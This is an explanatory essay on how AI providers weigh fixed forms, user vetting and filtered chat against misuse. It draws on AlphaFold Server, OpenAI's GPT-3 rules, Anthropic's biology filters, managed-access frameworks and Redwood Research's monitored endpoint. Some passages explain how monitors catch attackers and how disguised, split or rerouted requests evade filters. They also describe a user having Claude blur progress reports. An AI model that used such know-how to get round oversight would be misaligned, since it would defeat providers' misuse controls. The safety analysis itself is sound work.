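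Coverage works the same way for a statistical database. An analyst who needs an average can't get one from Diffix Elm, which returns only counts. But a database operator can also measure how much accuracy the answers lose by comparing each noisy count with the true one. An explanation or a patch has no true value to compare it with, so the triage company has to judge whether it served its purpose.

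### AlphaFold Server

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules. Researchers could download and change the code of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2. For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind opened a website, AlphaFold Server, but withheld the code and weights.

The website is a fixed-form interface. A user enters protein, DNA or RNA sequences, picks any ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) from a list, and receives a predicted structure. The list covers biologically common ligands such as ATP and chlorophyll, according to *AlphaFold Server*, part of a training course from the European Bioinformatics Institute. A chemist can't add a new drug to the list. Each job can contain up to 5,000 tokens, counting each amino acid, each letter of DNA or RNA and each ligand atom as one. Users could run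 ten jobs a day at launch and later 20, and can now run 30. The terms forbid commercial use and training similar models on the results.

These limits affect some users far more than others. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could manage with a few jobs, but people who develop methods need to run very large numbers of them. For example, testing every pair among 100 proteins takes 4,950 jobs, which would have taken one user 495 days at launch and would still take 165 days now.

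Users can get around the daily cap, but it takes time. EMBL-EBI suggests saving extra jobs and submitting them after midnight, when the quota renews. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* proposed having a dozen students log in. At 20 jobs each per day, they could test all 4,950 pairs in three weeks, though someone who wanted to misuse the server could do the same. Extra accounts don't help when the server lacks a ligand, so a chemist with a new drug couldn't use it to see how the drug binds.

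Workarounds can also use up the space in a job. The model doesn't account for the position of a cell's membrane, which matters for proteins embedded in one. EMBL-EBI cites reports that adding 50 to 100 fatty acid molecules, such as oleic acid, imitates the membrane. The server leaves out hydrogen and counts each of oleic acid's other 20 atoms as a token, so this workaround uses 1,000 to 2,000 of the job's 5,000 tokens.

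### The protest and the release

Six days after the paper appeared, ten scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest, which more than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that ten predictions a day were too few to verify the paper's claims or use the model on a large scale. They also complained that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, that the model could handle new drug-like molecules, because the server didn't accept them. Dunbrack had repeatedly asked for the code while reviewing the paper and hadn't received it. DeepMind did publish pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but the scientists expected that turning it into a working program would take months.

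Only the first two complaints are about the form. A website that accepted any molecule and any number of jobs would have resolved both, but reviewers still couldn't have checked the code, and researchers couldn't have studied the model's inner workings. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that his group had built a version of AlphaFold 2 that researchers could retrain. They found that it could predict the rough geometry of one common protein structure, the beta sheet, even after training only on another, the alpha helix. Researchers couldn't have discovered this just by running predictions on a finished model.

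After the letter gathered more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that they published the code on 11 November 2024, just over six months after the paper. The licence still excludes commercial use, and researchers have to request the weights, which Google DeepMind grants at its "sole discretion".

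According to Google DeepMind's *Known Issues*, the downloadable model and the server use the same weights and equivalent code, although there is a discrepancy in the related sequences they use to make predictions. The downloadable model accepts custom ligands and has no daily quota. Researchers' gains in November therefore came almost entirely from the change in access.

By then other groups had begun building alternatives. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* describes two models based on AlphaFold 3. Ligo Biosciences had released one without usage restrictions, but it could do only part of what AlphaFold 3 does. Chai Discovery offered the other, Chai-1, through a web server with restrictions similar to DeepMind's. AlQuraishi's group had also started building its own version from the pseudocode. The restrictions thus also led researchers to repeat work DeepMind had already done,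 which a count of jobs on the server wouldn't measure.

### Why DeepMind limited the server

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for the limits. Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs, and Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". That explains why the server wouldn't model new drug molecules, the capability most valuable to Isomorphic.

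In *Nature*'s response, editor-in-chief Magdalena Skipper told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when deciding whether authors must share their code. She was describing the journal's general policy and didn't claim that DeepMind had withheld the code for this reason. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly told the press that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the potential benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

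Bryce Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, looked for a statement from DeepMind that biosecurity was a reason for the restrictions and found none. He contrasts this with AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model for studying rare genetic diseases. DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense, withheld parts of the model, and said it wanted to prevent unsafe uses.

The dispute is therefore good evidence of what users can lose under a narrow form, but not of how much safety the form can provide. DeepMind didn't design the limits to stop a particular kind of misuse, so there is no safety benefit to weigh against the lost research.

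### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 applications

When OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to developers in 2020, it reviewed every application before launch to prevent misuse. One of its main criteria was how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered programs especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. It recommended limits on topics and on the length of inputs and outputs, along with filters and human review. These rules gave developers a reason to build something close to a fixed form, though they didn't require one.

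Applicants had to state how much text users could enter and how much the model could return. They also sent OpenAI a video showing how the application handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate request. A narrow program had a good chance of approval. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a book for developers, presents an example that answers questions only from a file of prepared answers, and concludes that the program falls into OpenAI's category of "almost-always approvable" applications.

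OpenAI was much stricter with general chatbots. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an OpenAI employee told one developer that open-ended chatbots were a "disallowed use case". Another developer then quoted the written guidelines, which occasionally allowed social chatbots with very strong controls on topics and types of response, but added, "We do not encourage these". In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, OpenAI's documentation lists the risks behind the rules, such as false medical information, discriminatory language and encouragement of self-harm. The developer who started the thread replied that a character in a game was unlikely to mislead anybody about their health. The rules had changed halfway through this developer's project, and OpenAI no longer allowed it.

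The game designer Jason Rohrer lost a finished product, Project December, which let people customise a GPT-3 chatbot. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. NDTV reports that OpenAI gave Rohrer the choice of limiting the project or closing it, and asked him to add automated monitoring. He refused the monitoring, and in 2021 OpenAI cut off his access. Cases like these show what kinds of application the rules prevented, but not how many. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to count the applications it refused and those that developers never submitted.

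OpenAI tested one of its restrictions, a cap on the length of the model's outputs, which it had imposed because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. In a pilot study, it allowed a small number of customers to generate longer texts. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the caps had "little effect on policy violations", and suggests that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. Customers in a small pilot may behave better than the public, so this isn't strong evidence about what would happen without any cap. But the cap kept honest users from generating long texts, and the pilot gave OpenAI little reason to think that the cap reduced misuse.

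OpenAI removed the rules in stages. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for developers, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021), but it still reviewed applications before launch. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records the later steps. From 25 October 2022, developers who followed the policies no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications, and relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. About three weeks later, it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, to the public.

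OpenAI's reasons for the last two steps are less clear. In the changelog, it wrote only that it was moving to an "outcomes-based approach" and would monitor for violations. Earlier that year it had said it wanted to avoid "excessive friction" for developers, and in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* a developer recalled long delays under the old system. So OpenAI probably thought monitoring could replace much of the review with less friction for developers, but it didn't publish a comparison of misuse before and after the change.

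### What outside researchers need

A sample of customers' requests would mostly miss people who want to study a model rather than use it for a task. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of access this research requires. The table shows the kinds of access used in the papers. "Internal" means that the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied. An API is an interface through which other software sends queries.

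| Research area | Papers | Internal | API | Open models | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Making models behave as intended | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Testing abilities and safety | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Explaining how models work inside | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Resistance to attacks and unusual inputs | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Only six papers relied entirely on an API, and five of those tested a model's abilities or safety, which often requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on making models behave as intended involved fine-tuning (training a finished model further), which an interface that only answers queries doesn't allow. Such an interface also doesn't let researchers see and change the numbers a model computes along the way, which they usually have to do to explain how it works.

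The interviews revealed losses that don't appear in published papers. Seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, said access affected which projects they took on. One described projects that their laboratory might have done with better access. Some researchers wanted to study abilities that appear only in the largest models, but the best models they could download were too weak.

Missing information about a model can also spoil research that an interface does allow. Eight interviewees raised this problem. One wanted to know whether training a model on people's ratings of its answers could cause new and worrying behaviour. Without the training data, a researcher can't tell whether the model developed the behaviour itself or copied it from a text in that data. Bucknall and Trager also describe a published explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the model had been trained on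 such ratings. The author later learned that the model had not been.

Bucknall and Trager recommend a separate interface that would let researchers fine-tune models, see the probabilities behind each answer, compare related models of different sizes, and keep using old versions so that others can repeat their experiments. Some of this access conflicts directly with protecting the model, since Carlini and colleagues used such probabilities to copy a model's last layer. Bucknall and Trager would give the more sensitive kinds of access only to trusted researchers, and only as much as each project needs.

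A fixed form can prevent researchers from writing their own prompts, which even an ordinary API allows. They could still use the triage company's severity labels to measure how often the service is wrong, or whether it rates flaws in some programming languages too low. But if a general model produces the labels, they couldn't find out what else the model can do or how it would behave if someone bypassed the form.

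Subsidies can make research cheaper without giving researchers deeper access. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that it was expensive to run enough queries for statistically reliable results. OpenAI was already subsidising some researchers' queries at the time. Outside researchers can apply to its *Researcher Access Program* for up to $1,000 in credits, but only for models that are already available to the public. These credits don't help researchers who need to see inside a model. The release of AlphaFold 3's weights, by contrast, gave academic researchers the kind of access they had asked for.

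### People who gain from a simple form

AlphaFold Server also gave access to people who couldn't have run the model themselves. It is free for non-commercial research and works in a browser with a Google account. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* page promotes it as a tool that anyone can use "regardless of access to resources", which is true at least for hardware. To use the downloadable version, a laboratory needs a suitable computer, someone who can install the software, and DeepMind's permission to use the weights. A biologist with none of these benefits much more from a few predictions a day on the server than from the downloadable code.

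A provider should therefore measure the loss separately for each group of users, comparing the form with what that group could realistically use instead. In an invented example, 1,000 protein tasks come from two groups, with the following results.

| Users | Tasks | Completed with the server | Completed with the downloaded model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biologists without programming skills | 600 | 480 | 60 |
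| Specialists in computational biology | 400 | 80 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 420 |

Users complete more tasks overall with the server, but the specialists can't complete four out of five of theirs. The provider would miss this reason for their protest if it looked only at the total. Replacing the server with a download to satisfy them would shut out most of the biologists, who couldn't use it. Users would complete 840 tasks if the provider offered both and each group used the version that suited it.

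Beginners may also do better with a form than with open chat, because a menu shows them what they can ask for. So the triage company should include new maintainers in its test as well as its own engineers, who already know what to type in either interface.

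## Choosing between fixed forms, vetted users and guarded chat

A fixed form that suits beginners may leave out what specialists need. A provider that wants to serve both can instead vet users before giving them access, or offer everyone open chat and rely on refusals and filters to block dangerous requests (guarded chat).

Suppose a maintainer and a criminal each ask the software triage company for three things concerning the same flaw: a severity rating, a patch, and a working attack to test whether the patch holds. The table shows what each would probably get.

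| Request | Fixed form with labels and catalogue fixes | Open chat for vetted maintainers | Guarded chat for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | Both get it | Only the maintainer gets it | Both get it |
| Patch | Neither gets it | Only the maintainer gets it | Both usually get it |
| Working attack | Neither gets it | Only the maintainer gets it | Usually neither, unless the criminal disguises the request |

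A criminal cannot get the patch or the attack from the fixed form, however they word the request, but can still learn which flaw is critical. Maintainers who need a patch cannot get one either, even if they prove they are honest. A query that helps an attacker looks like any other valid query in the log, so the company may learn of misuse only from a victim.

Vetting keeps strangers out and gives maintainers everything they ask for, but it doesn't stop a dishonest maintainer or someone who has stolen a maintainer's account. It is hardest on people who can't easily prove who they are, such as a volunteer who maintains a library under a pseudonym. If misuse comes to light, the company has a name to start from, though it may belong to someone whose account was stolen. The company is less likely to notice that it has wrongly turned someone away, since a rejected volunteer may go elsewhere.

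Guarded chat doesn't require users to apply for access, and it stops people who ask plainly for something harmful. It can miss a request that a user disguises or splits into pieces, and it often refuses honest people whose work looks like an attack, such as the maintainer testing the patch. The company soon hears about unnecessary refusals because those people complain, but the criminals it failed to stop don't report its mistakes. Once someone publishes a disguise that works, others can copy it until the company fixes the filter.

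### What filters stop and what they cost

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the biology filter on Fable 5, a model it offers to the public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems check requests and answers. When one of them detects restricted biology, the user's request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use the model for other work while it refined the filter. It then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut diverted requests by about 85% in its tests.

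That figure describes a change, so the share of questions still diverted depends on the starting point. If the first version diverted 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would divert about 14. The change mostly helps patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

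Anthropic also checked that the new filter still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not report a detection rate alongside the 85%. Judging a filter requires both rates, because one that blocks nothing has no false alarms. TwinGate, the system that links requests by their content, has a published detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. At those rates, a service that received a million honest requests and 100 harmful ones would stop 76 of the harmful ones and refuse up to 2,000 honest ones. Biologists would probably be refused more often than most users, because their ordinary requests look more like harmful ones.

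Running the same model with and without a filter also shows how much the filter reduces performance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference is an average over many sciences, so it could hide a large loss in one of them. For protein design, Anthropic lists a score for Mythos but none for Fable 5.2.

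### Four levels of risk for biological tools

Vetting every user of every biological tool would burden many people for little benefit. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose matching the checks to the risk. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Their framework has four risk levels and sets easier terms for people who use a tool on the developer's servers than for those who download it.

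| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
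| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automatic check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in such tools. To show a reason for access, the user also gives stronger proof of identity, such as government identification or a video call, and evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. A user who needs access for a specific project must also document the project, which the developer might verify by checking a grant or contacting a colleague who knows about the plans.

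A developer raises a tool's level if it was built on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello present these criteria as starting points, since nobody has yet established the best way to assess such tools.

The hosted terms are easier because the developer keeps control of the model and can watch how people use it. Several interviewees said that even counting a user's queries could reveal unusual behaviour.

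The framework sets the same terms for all hosted interfaces, whether or not they are fixed forms. The difference could matter a great deal for a high-risk tool, such as a model that can predict whether a variant of a virus will escape a vaccine. One interface might let users generate variants, while another only returns a yes or no for variants that doctors have already found in patients. The second could reasonably have less strict terms. But the developer would have to restrict inputs as well as outputs, because a user who could submit any variant could search for the most dangerous one.

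Automated users complicate the assessment. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general AI systems with biological tools may create abilities that aren't apparent when testers examine either alone. A form that seems safe because few people could interpret its output is less safe if an agent can interpret it for them. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought a hosted interface with basic identity checks could help keep such agents out.

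### Three proposals for checking users

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) base the scheme in *Know Your Scientist* on the rules that require banks to identify customers and watch for suspicious payments. They argue that checking content works badly in biology because software that compares sequences with known pathogens misses new designs, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous.

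One scheme for vetting users has three tiers. In the first, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and vouches for the purpose. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust and rejects anyone on certain government sanctions lists. In the second tier, software screens the tool's outputs, and staff compare anything suspicious with the researcher's declared purpose. A vaccine developer may have a good reason to generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, but someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would have to explain them. In the third tier, the host looks for unusual patterns over time, and a person decides whether to suspend access.

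Researchers without an institution would need one to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of users they have banned, so that those users can't just move to another service. But one host's mistaken ban could then shut a researcher out of every service that uses the list.

Wybitul would check credentials only when an answer falls into a risky category. Most people could chat as before, and only those who asked for something like advanced virology would have to verify their affiliation. His initial two-category version requires no verification for ordinary content, but requires an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. If the system classifies an answer as high-risk with high confidence, it refuses an unverified user and lists the missing credentials. In borderline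 cases it answers, keeps a more detailed log and reviews the exchange later. It refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

Sorting answers into categories still requires a filter. Wybitul suggests building one into the model as a small module trained only on examples of a risky subject. When an answer requires that knowledge, the module activates, and separate software checks the user's credentials before the answer continues. Because the filter would be part of the model, a user couldn't exploit a gap between a capable model and a weaker one that monitors it. The design is still theoretical for large models. The rule for borderline cases also has a drawback, because an attacker whose requests stay borderline gets answers before any review.

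A third proposal is to put the risky subject in a separate service. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models, suggests removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data. The developer would train a second model on that data and offer it through a separate endpoint. Users would submit a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. The higher price would discourage them from using the endpoint for other subjects and help pay for monitoring. Several AI models would rate each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI.

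The monitors don't have to be very good if an attacker needs many answers. Suppose they have a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, and a bioweapon takes 100 queries. The chance of missing all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. If ten answers are enough, that falls to about 40%. The calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each query is independent of the others, so it fails if the attacker finds a disguise that works every time. And if 200 people tried, at least one would probably succeed. Redwood Research's response is to strengthen or close the endpoint once there are more than three open FBI investigations.

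Under an optional rule in the proposal, the endpoint could reject queries that don't seem to be about biology, since an attacker might otherwise hide a biology question inside something the monitors can't interpret. This would make the endpoint a little more like a fixed form, but still much looser than a menu, because a model has to judge each query.

Redwood Research didn't think a separate endpoint would work for cybercrime, because the main model has to be able to program. It expected criminals to use AI mainly as cheap labour, so that each query would do little damage and the developer could tolerate more mistakes. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has described an attacker who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

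### How providers offer their strongest models

OpenAI gives vetted organisations access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. When OpenAI launched the model in April, it accepted only business customers in the United States. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. Anyone can use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

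OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two further routes to the same model. OpenAI pays for access for trusted developers who are building defences against biological threats, and it admits selected US and allied government bodies that work on public health or biodefence. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate scheme for the company's other models, under which vetted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but the models still block anything associated with making weapons.

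Anthropic offers its strongest model to the public with filters, as Fable, and to vetted biologists and security teams with fewer restrictions, as Mythos. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. It plans to let some customers store the data themselves while automated monitoring runs on their systems. Until then, some security customers who were already exempt from data retention can stay exempt.

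The filters block access to a good deal of ability. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic offers more widely, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Someone who got around those safeguards would have a model nearly as capable as the one vetted users have, at least on this test.

All of these programmes give vetted users open chat or agents rather than a fixed form. That makes sense for drug discovery, where a researcher may need to read papers, write code and plan experiments. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that some experts would prefer systems built for one research purpose, such as AlphaFold, to agents that can plan and act by themselves. A provider could give most researchers a narrow tool and reserve agents for those whose work needs them.

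### Scientists whose purpose stayed unclear

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which working scientists used its models for biology that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic had read many of their conversations and investigated their accounts, but didn't claim to know that any of them intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that this uncertainty was one reason Anthropic withheld their names.

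One scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked every exchange about the application. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer later added a way to send refused requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the developer returned within days.

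Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's better models blocked this work, so the researcher continued with two older, weaker models. Anthropic judged that these gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study planning.

The filters let the other three cases through. In about an hour, a customer of an account reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that disables the body's defences. Anyone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable those defences would need to identify the same gene. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One had collected molecules that could lead to painkillers or to paralysing agents. The other, who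 worked for a national research programme, told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxin and viral protein were involved.

Vetting would have exposed the false accounts and resellers, but it might not have shown what the research was for. The bird flu researcher appeared to be affiliated with a credible institution. In Feldman and colleagues' scheme, that institution would vouch for the work, which doesn't help if the institution is the reason for concern. Even an honest researcher may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

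A fixed form helps only when the good and bad uses need different answers. For the venom research, a service could rate molecules for their effect on pain but not for paralysis, although some might do both. No form could separate the two uses of the orthopoxvirus research, because both require knowing which gene does what.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to provide the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, combined with filters and enough stored data to detect misuse. Its cases support the use of stored data and accounts, since Anthropic found most of the warning signs by linking exchanges to each other and to institutions. They are weaker evidence that a provider can tell which scientists to trust. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using its models from unsupported countries, which it could establish without deciding what their research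 was for.

### Too much power for developers

All three safeguards let a private company decide what knowledge people may use, and vetting also lets it decide who counts as a scientist. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A company may also have a commercial reason for its limits, as Google DeepMind did when it kept new drug molecules out of AlphaFold Server.

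Governments can use the same controls. According to Anthropic's Mythos page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved their access. Customers can lose a hosted model overnight through no fault of their own, which can't happen with a model they have downloaded.

Defenders of these controls reply that access can be fairer than it sounds. Carter and Butchello want developers to publish criteria and apply them consistently, but flexibly enough for unusual applicants, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to make the decision. They also point out that a hosted tool, like AlphaFold Server, reaches people who couldn't run a downloaded one. Wybitul proposes publishing the requirements in advance and having outside organisations verify users. Feldman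 and colleagues would leave much of the vetting to research institutions and see little reason for unaffiliated people to have unsupervised access to tools that could design a pandemic pathogen.

These measures would make decisions fairer and share some of them among more people, but the developer would still control the model. There is a strong case for letting it withhold a tool that could help start a pandemic, but a weak one for letting it withhold a tool that rates software flaws. A fixed form has the advantage of treating everyone alike without requiring the developer to judge anyone's character. But the developer still chooses which questions people can ask, so users need some way to challenge what it leaves out.

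### Models that anyone can download

Someone refused by a hosted service can turn to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can vet them or read their queries. Redwood Research says that its proposal does nothing about misuse of such models. In its September report, Anthropic describes a researcher in China who used Claude to build software for electronic warfare and connected it to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic banned the accounts but couldn't cut off the other model.

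The usual reply is that controls on a hosted model still matter while it is better than the models anyone can download. The bird flu researcher went on working with weaker models and, in Anthropic's judgement, got much less help from them. A hosted tool may also depend on data that nobody else has. Carter and Butchello treat new experimental data as a reason to raise a tool's risk level because such data are scarce and can give a model unusual abilities. Developers can also reduce this problem by not releasing the most dangerous models for download. Under the NTI framework, only tools at the lowest risk level would be open for anyone to download.

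Restricting a task on a hosted model protects against misuse only while that model does the task better than models anyone can download. Before restricting a task, a provider should have testers attempt it with the best downloadable model. If they do just as well as with the hosted model, the restriction burdens honest users while protecting almost nobody. If they do much worse, the restriction is worth considering, and the provider should repeat the test whenever a better downloadable model appears.

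### A decision procedure

A provider should go through these steps separately for each kind of task, because different kinds may need different safeguards.

1. **Find out what an attacker would gain.** Compare the planned service with public sources and downloadable models. If it adds little, use open chat with ordinary refusals and filters. General programming help and basic biology belong here.

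2. **See whether a form can do the work.** Collect real tasks and measure the form's coverage for each group of users. If the form covers most of what they need, test what the permitted answers reveal in combination and what a user could find by searching for the highest or lowest score. If those results are harmless, offer the form to everyone without identity checks. A tool that predicts whether two proteins interact may qualify.

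3. **Protect private records separately.** If the answers come from confidential data, a fixed form isn't enough by itself. Add differential privacy, or an auditor if the service meets the conditions for one, and give each user a single named account.

4. **Vet the users of a dangerous form.** If the form covers the work but some answers could help an attacker, keep the form and restrict who can use it. This suits a tool that designs variants of a virus for gene therapy. The form limits what a dishonest or careless user can get, and the vetting makes it harder for one person to collect answers through many accounts.

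5. **If no form is broad enough, count the answers an attacker needs.** When serious harm takes hundreds of exchanges, monitoring has many chances to catch it. The provider can offer guarded chat to the public and send dual-use requests to a vetted programme, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. When a few answers could be enough, monitoring is likely to come too late, so the provider should give those answers only to vetted users with a specific project.

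6. **Plan for cases where the purpose stays unclear.** If honest and harmful users need the same answer and vetting can't tell them apart, decide by the worst plausible result. For a software flaw that the maintainers can fix within a day, the provider can answer and keep a log. For a change that could make a virus spread more easily between people, it should refuse everyone, including the researchers who would have used the answer well.

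The triage company would use several safeguards. It would offer severity labels and catalogue fixes to anyone through the form, after checking that attackers couldn't learn much more from the labels than from public records. It would send patches privately to registered maintainers. It would give working attacks only to security teams that had shown they were responsible for the software, and it would log those requests. Beginners with general questions about software security could use a guarded chat.
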